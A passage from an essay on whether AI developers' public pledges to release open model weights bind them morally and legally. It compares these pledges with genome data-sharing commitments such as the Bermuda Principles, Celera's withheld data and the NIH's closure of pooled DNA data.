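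A company that promises open release owes a duty to everyone the pledge addressed, whether or not they believed it, so a poor record of keeping promises does not reduce that duty. Late in life, Raz wrote that the point of promising is to offer a particular kind of assurance. Faggion (2025), in *Promises as protected reasons*, calls it normative assurance and argues that Raz needed this idea to support his claim about exclusionary reasons.

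Raz was thinking mainly of individuals, and he noted that the value of such powers needs a somewhat different explanation when institutions hold them. The power to bind itself is valuable to an AI developer because it lets the developer persuade people to build on a model that does not exist yet, which it could not otherwise do.

The audience is a harder problem. The philosopher Stephen Darwall holds that a promise exists only if the recipient accepts it, or at least does not reject it, and the public cannot accept anything as a body. Hallie Liberto uses cases in which the recipient is absent or not yet identified to argue that the duty can begin before the recipient accepts. On her view, a company's pledge can be a promise to a start-up founded three months later.

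H. L. A. Hart described the person who receives a promise as having temporary authority over the promised conduct. Ordinarily that includes authority to let the promisor off. Each recipient of a public pledge, such as a hosting firm, can waive only its own claim, so a company cannot escape the pledge by asking its audience for permission.

### When danger cancels the duty and when it outweighs it

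A reason cancels a duty when the promisor no longer has to keep the promise or make up for not keeping it. A reason only outweighs the duty when the promisor is right to break the promise but still owes something for breaking it. Someone who stops to help an injured cyclist on the way to a promised lunch does the right thing but still owes the friend a phone call. If the friend had already cancelled the lunch, that person would owe the friend nothing.

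If a promise includes a safety exception, the company has no duty to publish once the exception's conditions are met, because it never promised to publish in that case. A change in the company's interests does not remove the duty on any of the four accounts, because nobody could rely on a promise that lapsed whenever it became inconvenient.

The disputed case is a release that would endanger third parties. One can argue that promising to do something terrible creates no duty to do it. The people whom a released model might help to kill never agreed to the promise, and the company had no right to give away their safety. On this view, a pledge to publish such a model was never binding, and the company violates no obligation by withholding it.

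This is right about publishing, but the company may still owe something to the people who acted on its pledge. The release looked acceptable when the company made the pledge, and these people's losses are the same whether the duty to publish lapsed or was outweighed.

The four accounts mostly point the same way, though by different routes:

- On Scanlon's account, grave danger is a special justification for not performing. But he also defended a principle of loss prevention: anyone who has led others to expect something must take reasonable steps to keep them from losing by it, for example by warning them.
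- On the reliance account, the danger does nothing to reduce the losses, so the company has to prevent them or repair them.
- On Rawls's account, it depends on whether the practice recognises danger as an excuse. If it does, the rule no longer requires release. That comes closest to cancelling the duty.
- On Raz's account, the promise excludes most opposing reasons without excluding all of them. Lost revenue is out. The risk of mass death stays in and can outweigh the promise.

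Raz's account therefore best explains why a small but real risk of catastrophe can justify withholding a model, while a very large sum of money cannot.

Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that when one party to an agreement comes to fear that the other will not perform, the fear is an excuse only if it arises from "some new fact" after the agreement. He reasoned that something that did not stop a person from promising should not excuse them later. By that standard, the permanence of a release is no excuse, but a test result showing that the finished model gives unexpected help with biological weapons can be. A developer that promised without thinking about such risks should still withhold a dangerous model, but it is more to blame because it invited people to rely on a promise it had not examined.

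A company that rightly withholds a promised model still owes an explanation detailed enough for outsiders to judge, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. It also owes notice as soon as it seriously doubts that it will publish, because people can keep spending money in reliance on the promise until they hear otherwise. OpenAI did this reasonably well when it delayed its open-weight model in July 2025.

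The company also owes the closest substitute for the promised model that avoids the hazard. That could be a smaller model, controlled access for vetted researchers, hosted access at a fixed price, or money. One justified breach does not end the promise, just as someone who promised to quit smoking and lapses once is still bound not to smoke tomorrow. If the hazard later disappears, for instance because equally capable models are already public, the company should release the model.

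### Contract and promissory estoppel

Courts enforce far fewer promises than morality does. US law offers several routes, and each was built for a different kind of promise.

A contract normally requires an offer, an acceptance and consideration, meaning something that each side gives in exchange. In an interview with O'Connor (2013), Jorge Contreras, a law professor who studies companies' public promises about patents, said that a one-sided statement on a website has none of these attributes, even when its maker intends it to be binding.

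When a company promises a standards body that it will license its patents on fair terms, courts have treated the promise as a contract with that body and let outside manufacturers enforce it as intended beneficiaries, according to Sidak's *The FRAND Contract*. The same rule could apply to an AI developer that made its pledge in an agreement with a funder or an industry body, if the agreement was clearly intended to benefit the model's future users. A customer who paid for a service partly because the contract promised the weights would have a simpler claim.

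Promissory estoppel suits public pledges better because it needs no exchange. Its best-known statement is section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of US case law that courts often follow but need not. A person seeking to enforce a promise under section 90 has to show four things:

1. The other side made a promise.
2. It should reasonably have expected the promise to cause action, or to cause someone to hold back from acting.
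3. The promise did cause this.
4. Only enforcement can avoid injustice.

The court may then limit the remedy as justice requires. The first Restatement contained an earlier version of the rule in 1932. The second extended it to reliance by a "third person", someone other than the direct recipient of the promise, which matters when a company makes its pledge to a journalist or on social media. Metzger and Phillips, in *Promissory Estoppel and Third Parties*, call the doctrine's spread perhaps the most significant development in twentieth-century contract law. *The Waning of Promissory Estoppel* reports that scholars, much like the philosophers, disagree about whether liability comes from the reliance or the promise itself, and that they also disagree about how to measure damages.

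A statement of intent fails at the first step. A pledge to release "some" models "soon" may fail too, because a court cannot tell what to enforce. Contreras saw the third step as the obstacle, because the claimant must have relied on the specific promise. A company that makes wireless devices deals with hundreds of standards and hundreds of thousands of patents, so it can rarely show that one patent owner's statement influenced it.

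### Reliance by a whole market

Contreras (2015), in *A Market Reliance Theory for FRAND Commitments and Other Patent Pledges*, proposed to remove that obstacle by presuming reliance, an idea he borrowed from US securities law. An investor who loses money after a listed company makes a false statement does not have to prove they read it, because the share price already reflects what the company says. The Supreme Court accepted this "fraud on the market" theory in Basic v. Levinson in 1988. Contreras argued that a public patent pledge should likewise bind its maker towards anyone in the relevant market, except users the maker could show had knowingly rejected it. The duty would also pass to anyone who later bought the patents.

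Contreras did not want to enforce every public statement. In *Patent Pledges* (2015), he asked whether a company would reasonably expect its pledge to make others act or hold back. The table lists his four kinds of pledge and his answer for each, with invented examples of AI promises in the last column.

| Kind of pledge | What the company wants | Should it bind? | A comparable promise about AI |
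|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement | Others adopt its technology | Yes | "Build on our platform; we will publish the weights in June" |
| Collective action | Others make the same pledge | Usually | "We will publish our safety-tested models and call on other laboratories to do the same" |
| Voluntary restraint | A regulator, a court or the market trusts it | Sometimes | "If you approve this merger, we will keep releasing weights" |
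| Philanthropic | A better public image | Seldom | "We will share AI with all humanity" |

Meta's 2026 pledge to open Muse Spark 1.2 looks like an inducement to developers. Altman's sweeping remark at OpenAI's launch in 2015 sounds philanthropic, but it also helped recruit researchers. Under Contreras's test, those researchers would have a better claim than the general public.

The theory would help less with promises to release weights than with patent pledges. A manufacturer can infringe a pledged patent without knowing that the patent or the pledge exists, and the presumption of reliance protects it. Hardly anyone builds a product on a specific unreleased model without having heard that its developer will release it, so people who rely on a pledge of weights can usually prove it from emails and spending records. The presumption would mainly help small users who didn't keep those records.

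Contreras also limited the presumption to markets where pledges are fairly common and well understood. Promises about future weights are few, often vague and often late, so a court might reasonably decline to presume that a whole market relies on them.

Patent pledges and pledges to release weights also differ in what a court would have to order. A user sued by the owner of a pledged patent can raise the pledge as a defence. To enforce a developer's promise to release weights, a user would have to sue and ask a judge to order a publication that no appeal court could undo. Judges are likely to prefer awarding money. The theory is in any case a scholar's proposal, and when *Playing Nice With Patents* appeared, no court had tested the voluntary patent pledges it examined.

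### Licences and consumer protection

An irrevocable licence protects people who already have the weights if the developer changes its mind, but it does not help people still waiting for them. Even if a developer licensed a model before publishing it, the licensees would only have permission to use weights they did not have.

Consumer-protection law applies even to statements that are not contracts. Contreras notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, treats companies' public statements about personal data as enforceable commitments. It could treat an AI developer's statements the same way if the developer advertised an open model to win customers.

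But the FTC chooses its own cases, and a disappointed user cannot sue under the federal statute, though some state laws allow private claims. The law is also aimed at deception, and a company that sincerely meant to publish and later changed its mind has broken its promise but has not necessarily deceived anyone. The case would be stronger against a developer that kept advertising a release after privately deciding against it.

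### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's dispute with OpenAI, which came closest to testing an AI developer's founding commitments in court, relied mainly on charitable trust law. Under a charitable trust, someone who receives property for a charitable purpose must use it for that purpose. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and moved to federal court that August.

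By the time of trial, Musk had two claims left against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, according to Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. He claimed that they had breached a charitable trust by turning a non-profit laboratory into a commercial company, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He wanted up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit structure unwound. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had excluded a false advertising claim in 2025, and California's attorney general had declined to join the case.

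Openness was a side issue in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer argued in closing that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to open sourcing and safety after its $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI replied that Musk had given his money without conditions, so he had no trust to enforce. It also denied promising to remain a non-profit forever and said Musk knew this, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

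On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, because he had known of the conduct he complained about for longer than the three-year limit. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims. According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had made a binding promise or broken it.

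Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, as the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would have difficulty, because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Press coverage up to early December 2026 reported no appeal ruling.

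The case barely changes the law on openness pledges. Musk sued as a donor, and researchers who wanted OpenAI's weights had no comparable position. A complete victory for Musk would have moved money and replaced executives, but it would not have required OpenAI to publish a model.

The time limit for bringing a claim is the part most relevant to other pledges. OpenAI closed its models gradually, and someone who waits until a vague commitment has plainly failed may find that the limit began to run years earlier. If a pledge includes a date, it is obvious when the developer has broken it.

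### A start-up that built on a promised model

Suppose that in March a developer announces, "We will publish the weights of our new model under an open licence by the end of August." A six-person start-up sells software that turns doctors' dictation into notes. The software runs inside hospitals because they will not let patient records leave the building. The founders choose the promised model, spend $300,000 preparing their product for it, and turn down a contract that would have required an older one. In late August the developer announces that in its tests the model gave serious help with making a biological weapon. The developer will offer the model only through an API.

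If the tests are sound, the start-up has no claim to the weights on any of the four moral accounts, but it does have a claim to be spared the losses that come from having believed the developer. The API is no substitute, since the records cannot go to the developer's servers, but a smaller model trained without the hazardous material or a payment might be. If the developer saw the worrying results in June and kept quiet, it is plainly responsible for what the start-up spent in July and August.

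The founders would probably lose a contract claim, because they paid the developer nothing and signed nothing. Their best claim is promissory estoppel, and they would not need Contreras's presumption, because their own records prove that they relied on the promise. The promise named a model and a date, and a developer that announces open weights should expect firms to prepare for them. The developer would reply that a prudent firm keeps a fallback and that withholding a dangerous model is not unjust. A judge could accept the second point and refuse to order publication, but still award the $300,000, minus the value of any work the start-up can reuse with another model. The start-up would find it harder to recover the profit from the contract it turned down.

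Small changes in the facts would change the answer. If the developer had written that it "hoped" to publish, the founders would have relied on that statement at their own risk. A written safety exception would have warned them, and they could then expect little more than prompt notice and proof that its conditions were met. If the developer's real reason for not publishing was that the API had become profitable, it would have no competing duty to weigh against the promise, and the case for paying the founders' lost profit as well would be much stronger.

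A serious objection to paying start-ups when a developer withholds a model in good faith is that it makes withholding a dangerous model more expensive than releasing it. Paying one firm would cost little compared with training a leading model, but paying thousands might not, and the developer could be tempted to interpret its test results too favorably. This is a reason to limit payments to what firms spent before the developer gave notice. The developer can reduce the bill further by stating in the original pledge which dangers would stop the release, so that firms know the risk before they spend anything.

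## Genome data pledges: rapid release, and how it was kept, revised and broken

The start-up in the last example would have to ask a court to enforce the developer's promise. Genome scientists in the 1990s had a quicker remedy, because two funders paid for most of their work and could stop paying laboratories that withheld data.

The Human Genome Project (1990–2003) was a publicly funded effort to read the whole sequence of human DNA. Its laboratories, in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and later China, agreed to publish data long before they could write papers about it. They usually published quickly, though seldom as quickly as the agreement suggested. They revised the rules in public several times. A private rival, Celera Genomics, also promised to share its human data regularly, but then sold access to it.

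### What the scientists agreed in Bermuda

Human DNA is a string of about three billion chemical letters, called bases. Sequencing machines read it in short fragments, and software joins overlapping fragments into longer stretches called assemblies. Staff then close gaps, correct errors and mark the genes to produce a finished sequence. Biologists traditionally released such data only with a journal article. In the early 1990s, US funders shortened the wait to six months after a laboratory produced the data.

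In February 1996, about 50 scientists from countries that were paying for large-scale sequencing met in Bermuda (Human Genome News, *International Large-Scale Sequencing Meeting*, 1996). The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, sponsored the meeting. About 99 percent of the human genome still had to be sequenced, and laboratories risked sequencing the same stretches twice. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who had led the sequencing of a nematode worm, proposed that everyone release data daily. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea to the worm laboratories, which shared unfinished data to catch errors and coordinate their work.

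The resulting text, the Bermuda Principles, is less strict than its reputation suggests. The version in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data* asks large publicly funded centres to release assemblies "as soon as possible", and says some centres would automatically release assemblies longer than 1,000 bases every day. Finished sequence was to go to the public databases immediately. All the sequence data was to be in the public domain.

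Guyer (1998), in *Statement on the Rapid Release of Genomic DNA Sequence*, summarised the first two Bermuda meetings as suggesting release within 24 hours of generating an assembly of 1,000 to 2,000 bases. The 24 hours therefore began once software had joined enough fragments, before anyone had checked the result. People usually remember a stricter rule. Contreras (2010), in *Bermuda's Legacy*, for example, describes an agreement to release all sequence data within 24 hours, which fits the later practice better.

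The scientists made the rule because daily release let laboratories see what others were doing and stopped the large centres from exploiting publicly funded data before anyone else saw it. It also obstructed companies that were applying for patents on gene fragments whose function nobody knew, because a published sequence is no longer new enough to patent by itself.

Some participants objected that unchecked data would mislead people. One complained of "baring their soul on a nightly basis", since everyone would see each mistake. Maynard Olson, a leading genome scientist, stayed away in protest and later said that a laboratory needed more than a day to tell whether its machine was working. Sulston answered that the daily data were only a pre-release, which people could use or ignore, and that finished sequence would still go through the usual checks.

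The meeting adopted the principles by a show of hands. Official reports described the vote as unanimous, though Olson doubts that even a majority really agreed. More importantly, participants voted "on a personal basis". Francis Collins, who ran the genome programme at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), recalled that most people in the room had no authority to commit their funders. According to the published text, legal constraints might prevent some centres from complying. The vote was a pledge by the scientists themselves, so outsiders could learn little from it about what governments would allow.

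### How funders turned the agreement into a condition of grants

The Wellcome Trust made the principles a condition of its human sequencing grants in 1996. On April 9 of that year, the NIH's genome centre, which soon became the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), asked for release "as rapidly as possible" in a summary attached to its own pilot grants. According to NHGRI (2003), the firmer rule came in April 1997, when the institute called on large-scale sequencing grantees to release assemblies of 2,000 bases or more within 24 hours of generating them.

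The NIH and the Wellcome Trust paid for about 90 percent of the project's human sequencing, so these conditions covered most of the work. Grantees who ignored them risked their funding. Patents were harder to control, because US law lets universities and companies own inventions they make with federal money. The NIH could only call raw sequence unsuitable for patenting and promise to watch for large-scale patent applications. Its grantees seem to have complied voluntarily.

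The project also allocated work in a way that penalised centres for withholding data. Laboratories registered the regions of the genome they intended to sequence. From 1997 a claim lasted one year at most, and a centre could claim only about three times as much sequence as it had released the year before. A centre that held data back would therefore have less to work on the following year, without anyone having to prove bad faith. Unreleased data also earned a centre no credit because, as Waterston recalled, it "didn't count" as part of the reference sequence.

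NHGRI later applied the same conditions to scientists who asked it to sequence particular regions. In a March 2001 notice, it told them they would not see the data before the public did (NHGRI 2001).

### Where compliance was uneven

Even well-funded laboratories often missed the daily target. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that centres seldom released data every day, especially before 1998. In 1997 some centres were releasing data only every three months for technical reasons, and similar problems continued into 1998. The project tolerated these delays because the laboratories were still releasing all their data to everyone at the same time.

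Delays that gave someone an advantage caused much more trouble, and differences in patent law explain many of them. In the United States, an inventor could publish and then apply for a patent within a year. Many other countries had no such grace period, so a German or French scientist who released a sequence overnight could lose the right to patent a real discovery based on it. Keeping the pledge was therefore a greater sacrifice for the Europeans than for the Americans who were urging them to do so.

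The German research ministry had set its own rules in 1995, before the Bermuda meeting. Laboratories in its programme put their data in a database, where they could keep it confidential for up to six months. A group of eight drug and chemical companies then had three months of privileged access before the data became public. The companies paid for an agency to handle patents and licences, but not for the sequencing.

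In March 1997 Collins and Aristides Patrinos, who ran the US Department of Energy's part of the project, wrote to the ministry that if Germany kept these restrictions, it would not be part of the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, who led Germany's sequencing consortium, threatened to turn down a grant of nearly 20 million marks unless he could publish at once. The ministry suspended the companies' privilege that month. By early 1998 it had formally lifted the privilege for the sequencing laboratories, but kept it in place for other genome laboratories until 2004. In 2013 the ministry said it could not trace any patents to the delay.

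In Japan, grantees had to send finished sequence to a government agency for review before publication, a process that could take six months. In March 1998 the American and British funders complained in writing that only one of four Japanese centres seemed to be releasing unfinished data as agreed. The agency then let its main sequencing leader follow the project's rules, but it did not change its written policy, and two other groups finished their grants under the old terms. The French national centre released its own human sequence daily but could not promise the same for its collaborations with other laboratories.

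The German ministry arguably broke no promise, since it had not adopted the principles. The scientists had made their pledge without their funder's approval, and they needed outside pressure to get permission to keep it. Any pledge has this problem when the people making it do not control what they are promising. A chief executive's remark on a podcast may have the same problem if the board has not agreed.

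### Celera's promise

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter, who had argued against daily release two years earlier, announced a company that would sequence the human genome faster and more cheaply than the public project. The company, soon named Celera, planned to sell subscriptions to its database and patent a limited number of important genes. Venter proposed to release the sequence data every three months, and suggested that the public project could sequence the mouse genome instead.

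Some critics then called for an end to federal funding of the public genome project, and a House committee held a hearing in June. Collins told the committee that Celera's plan to release data quarterly was "commendable" but weaker than the project's 24-hour rule. He warned that nothing obliged Celera to keep its promise and that it might reconsider if "business demands were to change or personnel were to change". Congress kept funding the public project. The Wellcome Trust increased its support, and the project moved its target for a finished sequence from 2005 to 2003.

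Celera never made the quarterly releases, perhaps partly because of its method. The public project worked through the genome region by region and could release each piece as it finished, while Celera broke up the whole genome at once and assembled the pieces by computer near the end. Maxson Jones and colleagues doubt that quarterly release would have meant much for such data. But Venter knew the method when he made the proposal, so the difficulty was no excuse by the standard that only a new fact excuses a promisor.

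Celera's investors also had reason to dislike free release. On March 14, 2000, President Bill Clinton and British Prime Minister Tony Blair issued a statement supporting free access to raw human genome data. Investors misread it as an attack on gene patents, and Celera's shares fell 19 percent that day, according to The Scientist's *Clinton, Blair Stoke Debate on Gene Data*. Three weeks later, Venter told another congressional hearing that Celera would make the entire sequence public after assembling and annotating it, according to BioCentury's *Celera crosses finish line* (2000).

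Celera published its paper in *Science* in February 2001, a day after the public project's paper came out in *Nature*. Scientists who published a sequence normally deposited it in GenBank, the free US database, but the editors of *Science* let Celera keep its data on its own website. Academic and non-profit researchers could use the data free of charge and patent what they found. They could take only one million bases at a time without further permission, Russo explains in *Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd*. That is about one three-thousandth of the genome. Most people who wanted more had to buy an expensive subscription. This was especially awkward for bioinformaticians, who study the whole sequence at once by computer.

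Celera could say it had made the sequence public because any academic could look at it, but someone who had heard Venter in 1998 or 2000 would have expected to download it and combine it with other data. The difference resembles that between having API access to a model and having its weights. Celera also depended on its rivals' openness. *The sequence of the human genome* (2001), its own paper, describes combining its data, which covered the genome about five times over, with public data that covered it nearly three times more.

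Don Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, later called the exception "an aberration" but would not rule out another. In 2005, about two years after the finished public sequence became available, Celera ended its subscription business and deposited its human data in GenBank. By then the data were worth much less to the company and to the scientists who had wanted them in 2001.

The important restrictions on Celera's genome data were in the terms of access to its database. The fear that Celera would use patents to control the genome proved exaggerated, as Venter received only 15 DNA patents from human sequencing, mostly from his work before Celera.

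### What closure cost

The economist Heidi Williams measured the effect of those terms in a 2013 study. Celera's control over a gene it had sequenced first lasted until the public project sequenced that gene too, after which anyone could get the sequence from GenBank. This took two years at most, and less time for some genes than for others.

Williams compared genes that only Celera had sequenced in 2001 with genes that the public project had already released. She also followed Celera's genes over time to see whether research on them increased after they became public. She measured later work by the scientific papers linking a gene to a disease or trait and the diagnostic tests based on the gene. Celera's terms reduced both by about 20 to 30 percent, and the effect outlasted the restrictions.

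The comparison over time measures each gene against itself, which addresses much of the concern that the public project sequenced the most interesting genes first and left Celera with genes that would have attracted less research anyway. It cannot rule out the effects of other changes that happened at the same time, but the two methods gave similar results.

The 20 to 30 percent loss is relative to what would have happened if the same genes had been public from the start. It does not settle whether Celera did more harm than good overall, since the company's arrival also pushed the public project to finish two years earlier than planned. Arguably, Celera's speed helped scientists but its access terms hurt them. Keeping the promise would have given scientists the benefit of that speed without the harmful terms, although Celera might not then have attracted investors.

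The study gives some support to the worry that releasing AI models late does not fully repair the harm of withholding them. Researchers who could not easily use a gene in 2001 had often chosen other projects by 2003. The loss may be smaller for AI models, because a researcher who cannot get one model's weights can often use another model, whereas nobody could substitute one gene for another.

### How the pledge was revised

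The public project changed its rules repeatedly. In 1998 the Bermuda participants extended them to mice and other organisms. Guyer noted that they did so as individual scientists and that the statement did not bind any funder.

In December 2000 NHGRI made a larger change, requiring weekly release of the raw readings. The 24-hour rule applied only to assemblies, and laboratories using Celera's whole-genome method produced none until late in a project, so they could have complied while releasing nothing for months. In return, NHGRI gave the laboratory that produced the readings the first chance to publish an analysis of the whole genome. Other scientists could use the readings for any other purpose.

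In early 2002 scientists began to argue about whether any such limit was right. In January 2003 the Wellcome Trust brought together about 40 people in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, including data producers, users, database staff, journal editors and funders. They reaffirmed the Bermuda Principles and extended them to other "community resource projects", whose main purpose is to create data or materials for other scientists to use.

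The Fort Lauderdale agreement divided the responsibility for keeping data open among three groups. The abridged text in a supplement to *Genomic data sharing* (2025) lists their duties:

- Funders should make free release a condition of funding and "vigorously ensure that this occurs".
- Producers should release data immediately and without restriction, and publish a description of the project at the start, with their plans for analysis. They should accept that some users will occasionally behave badly.
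- Users should cite the source and respect the producers' interest in publishing their own analysis first, though they remain free to use the data as they like.

NHGRI adopted this approach in a proposal the next month and dropped the formal restriction on use. Producers lost a written protection and were instead promised courteous treatment, which editors and peer reviewers were supposed to uphold. This hurt the sequencing centres, whose staff needed papers to build careers. But the centres had taken part in the decision, and NHGRI told them openly that they had to accept the risk of occasionally being scooped.

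A workshop in Toronto in May 2009 endorsed extending rapid release to other kinds of biological data, including chemical structures, as NHGRI reported, and set clearer limits on the duty. Participants recommended that funders require release before publication from projects that are large, produce reference data of broad use and have the support of the scientists involved. Smaller projects testing a particular hypothesis would need to release their data only with the paper. Data producers could ask for a protected period in which to publish first, but it should cover only overall analyses of the dataset and ideally end within a year. The participants also asked funders to state their release requirements when they first announce a grant.

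The NIH followed a similar procedure when it revised its policy for genomic data in 2014. According to NHGRI (2014), it published a draft in September 2013, considered public comments, and applied the final policy only to funding applications submitted for the January 25, 2015 deadline or later. Laboratories with older grants therefore knew which rules applied to them.

These revisions reflect competing aims that Contreras found behind genome release rules: coordination, scientific progress, limits on patents, protection of the people whose DNA was sequenced, and the producers' wish to publish first. The original principles put most weight on the first three. As projects began to collect identifiable medical data, funders had a reason to restrict some of it to protect privacy, apart from any interest in letting producers publish first.

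Data sharing can also fall short of a pledge that nobody has revised. The title of the UCSC Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* is a complaint that scientists have not kept up the sharing that the Bermuda Principles led people to expect.

### What separated revision from breach

The table compares the main changes by who made them, what notice people had, whether the change took back something already promised, and who could punish non-compliance.

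| Change | Who decided | Notice | Effect on data already promised | Who could impose a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on publishing from raw readings, 2000 | NHGRI | Published policy | None taken back; the raw readings were newly covered | NHGRI, over producers |
| Fort Lauderdale, 2003 | Producers, users, editors, database staff and funders | Public report, then a proposed policy | More freedom for users, less protection for producers | Funders over producers; editors and reviewers over users |
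| Toronto, 2009 | Scientists, funders, editors, lawyers and ethicists | Published recommendations | None; funders were to state terms in advance | Funders |
| NIH policy, 2014 | NIH, after public comment | Draft in September 2013 | None; applied to later applications | NIH |
| Celera, 1998 to 2001 | Celera, with *Science* agreeing the terms of the paper | Quarterly releases simply did not come | Restricted the same data it had offered to release | Nobody, though *Science* could have refused the paper |

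The strongest objection to Celera's conduct is that it restricted a genome it had already told Congress it would release. Meta did something similar, on a smaller scale, when it promised an open Muse Spark 1.2 and then attached commercial limits to it. The NIH, by contrast, could widen its policy in 2014 without wronging laboratories that had planned around the old one, because the new terms covered only later funding applications.

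Changes are also easier to trust when people on several sides make them, though this did not guarantee a good rule. NHGRI imposed the 2000 publication limit itself, and the limit favoured the laboratories that NHGRI funded. Users objected, and the funders removed it within about two years. Celera's users could also complain, but they had no say in the company's terms.

Notice matters because it limits how much people lose by relying on a pledge. Celera gave the public project little reason to rely on its promise, and fortunately Congress did not rely on it either. If Congress had followed Venter's suggestion and left the human genome to Celera, scientists would have had no free copy to fall back on. The harm from a broken pledge depends heavily on whether someone maintains an alternative.

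The comparison with AI is weakest on enforcement. The genome funders paid for the work, controlled entry to a prestigious project, and could act without going to court. *Science* had some power over Celera, since the company wanted a prominent paper, but used it only to negotiate better terms for academics. Most leading AI developers fund their models through investment and sales, so no funder can withhold a grant when they miss a release date, and many do not need to publish in a journal.

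Penalties may also explain less of the public project's record than its leaders thought. Most of its laboratories had no product to sell, so they gave up little by releasing their data except the chance to publish first. In Germany, where companies had a commercial interest in the data, the ministry gave way only after its partners threatened to exclude it. AI developers that sell access to their models are closer to Celera's position.

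## Genetic data withheld on grounds of risk

Celera restricted its genome data because it sold subscriptions to them. Scientists and funders who were not selling data have withheld genetic data because they thought releasing it could hurt people. Of four well-known cases from 2008 to 2013, two involved concerns about privacy and two involved fears that someone might use the data to make a weapon or start an epidemic. In each case, other researchers had good reason to expect open data, partly because the Bermuda Principles had encouraged the habit of sharing it.

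### Pooled DNA data at the NIH

To find the genes behind a common disease, researchers compare people who have it with people who don't, at hundreds of thousands of positions where human DNA often varies. Such a study produces private records for each participant and summary data for the whole group. The summary might show that 31 percent of the patients' gene copies carry a certain variant, against 28 percent in the healthy group. From 2006 the NIH posted summary data openly online, while anyone who wanted individual records had to apply to a committee. Scientists had downloaded the open data 491 times by the summer of 2008, according to *DNA Research Commons Scaled Back* (Clabby, 2009). Journals had also required authors to share summary data when they published (NIH, 2008).

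*Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that one person can be picked out of an average over a thousand people, which geneticists had assumed was impossible. The team was working mainly on a forensic problem, how to tell whether a suspect's DNA is in a trace that many people have left, but the same method works on the published averages of a medical study.

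The method uses three numbers at each position. The first is the person's own value, which is 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on whether they carry no copies, one copy or two copies of a variant. The others are the variant's frequency in the study group and its frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry. The calculation is:

D = |person − reference| − |person − group|

D is positive when the person is closer to the group than to the reference population. Averaged over many positions, D is roughly zero for someone outside the group but above zero for someone in it, because their own DNA has shifted the group's frequencies slightly towards them.

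One participant has only a tiny effect on a group's variant frequencies. Suppose that 30 percent of gene copies in the population carry a variant, the study has 1,000 participants, and one of them carries two copies. Including that person raises the group's expected frequency from 30 percent to 30.07 percent. Chance alone would typically move the frequency in a group that size by about one percentage point, some fifteen times as much, so a single position can't show whether the person took part. But averaging over 500,000 independent positions would shrink the chance errors about 700-fold without shrinking the person's effect. Neighbouring positions tend to be inherited together, so the real gain is smaller, but still large enough to detect participation.

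Homer and colleagues checked this by mixing DNA in the laboratory. In every mixture of more than 40 people, they identified all the contributors and nobody else, even when each person supplied only about 0.2 percent of the DNA. In mixtures of two people, the method also picked out contributors' relatives, so a parent's DNA was enough to detect a child's.

Someone using this method would already need a detailed genetic profile of the target from another source. They would learn only whether that person was in the study and, if so, whether in the patient group or the healthy group. For a study of addiction or a degenerative disease, revealing this could still harm the person.

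The NIH took its summary files off the open internet on August 25, 2008, four days before the paper came out. The Scientist's *NIH reins in genome access* reports that the Wellcome Trust and the Broad Institute, a genetics centre in Massachusetts, did the same. It also quotes David Craig, one of the paper's authors, who found the threat "kind of farfetched". Researchers could still apply for the summary data through the committees that handled individual records. In *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008), the NIH wrote that it did not expect to repost the full figures in their original form, though it was testing redacted versions.

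The closure disappointed researchers who had counted on open data, but the NIH also had a commitment to DNA donors. Studies typically assure donors that their identities will stay confidential, and officials were no longer sure they could keep that promise. The donors had the stronger claim because they could not remove their DNA from a published average, whereas researchers could still get the data by applying for it.

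The NIH took ten years to reopen access to summary results. It first combined summary data from many studies into one controlled dataset (NIH, *Compilation of Aggregate Genomic Data*). When it asked for public comment in 2017, some university associations still favoured controlled access (AAU, *Associations Ask NIH to Clarify Policies on Genomic Data Sharing*). On November 1, 2018, it announced unrestricted access to summary results from most studies (University of Miami, *NIH Updates Management of Genomic Summary Results Under GDS Policy*, 2018). Institutions could ask to keep sensitive studies closed, such as those of isolated communities or stigmatising traits. If they had not contacted the NIH by May 1, 2019, their existing results became public (NIH, *Genomic Summary Results (GSR) Update FAQs*, 2019).

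Green (2018), in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, explained that the NIH knew of no case in which anyone had identified a participant from summary results, apart from researchers demonstrating that it was possible. This is limited evidence that the risk was low, since a victim might never find out and the NIH had kept the complete files closed for most of the period. However, researchers had continued to publish some summary results in their papers, and other groups had built popular public databases of them. Anyone determined to identify participants therefore had plenty of data to work with throughout, and the closure probably prevented little.

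The harm from the closure is hard to measure because the NIH closed all its files at once, leaving no open group for comparison like the one economists had when they studied Celera's genes. Laura Lyman Rodriguez, an official at the genome institute, conceded to Clabby that the risk of exposing a donor was very small. Brad Malin, who studied genetic privacy at Vanderbilt University, expected the application process to hinder ordinary bioinformaticians looking for correlations.

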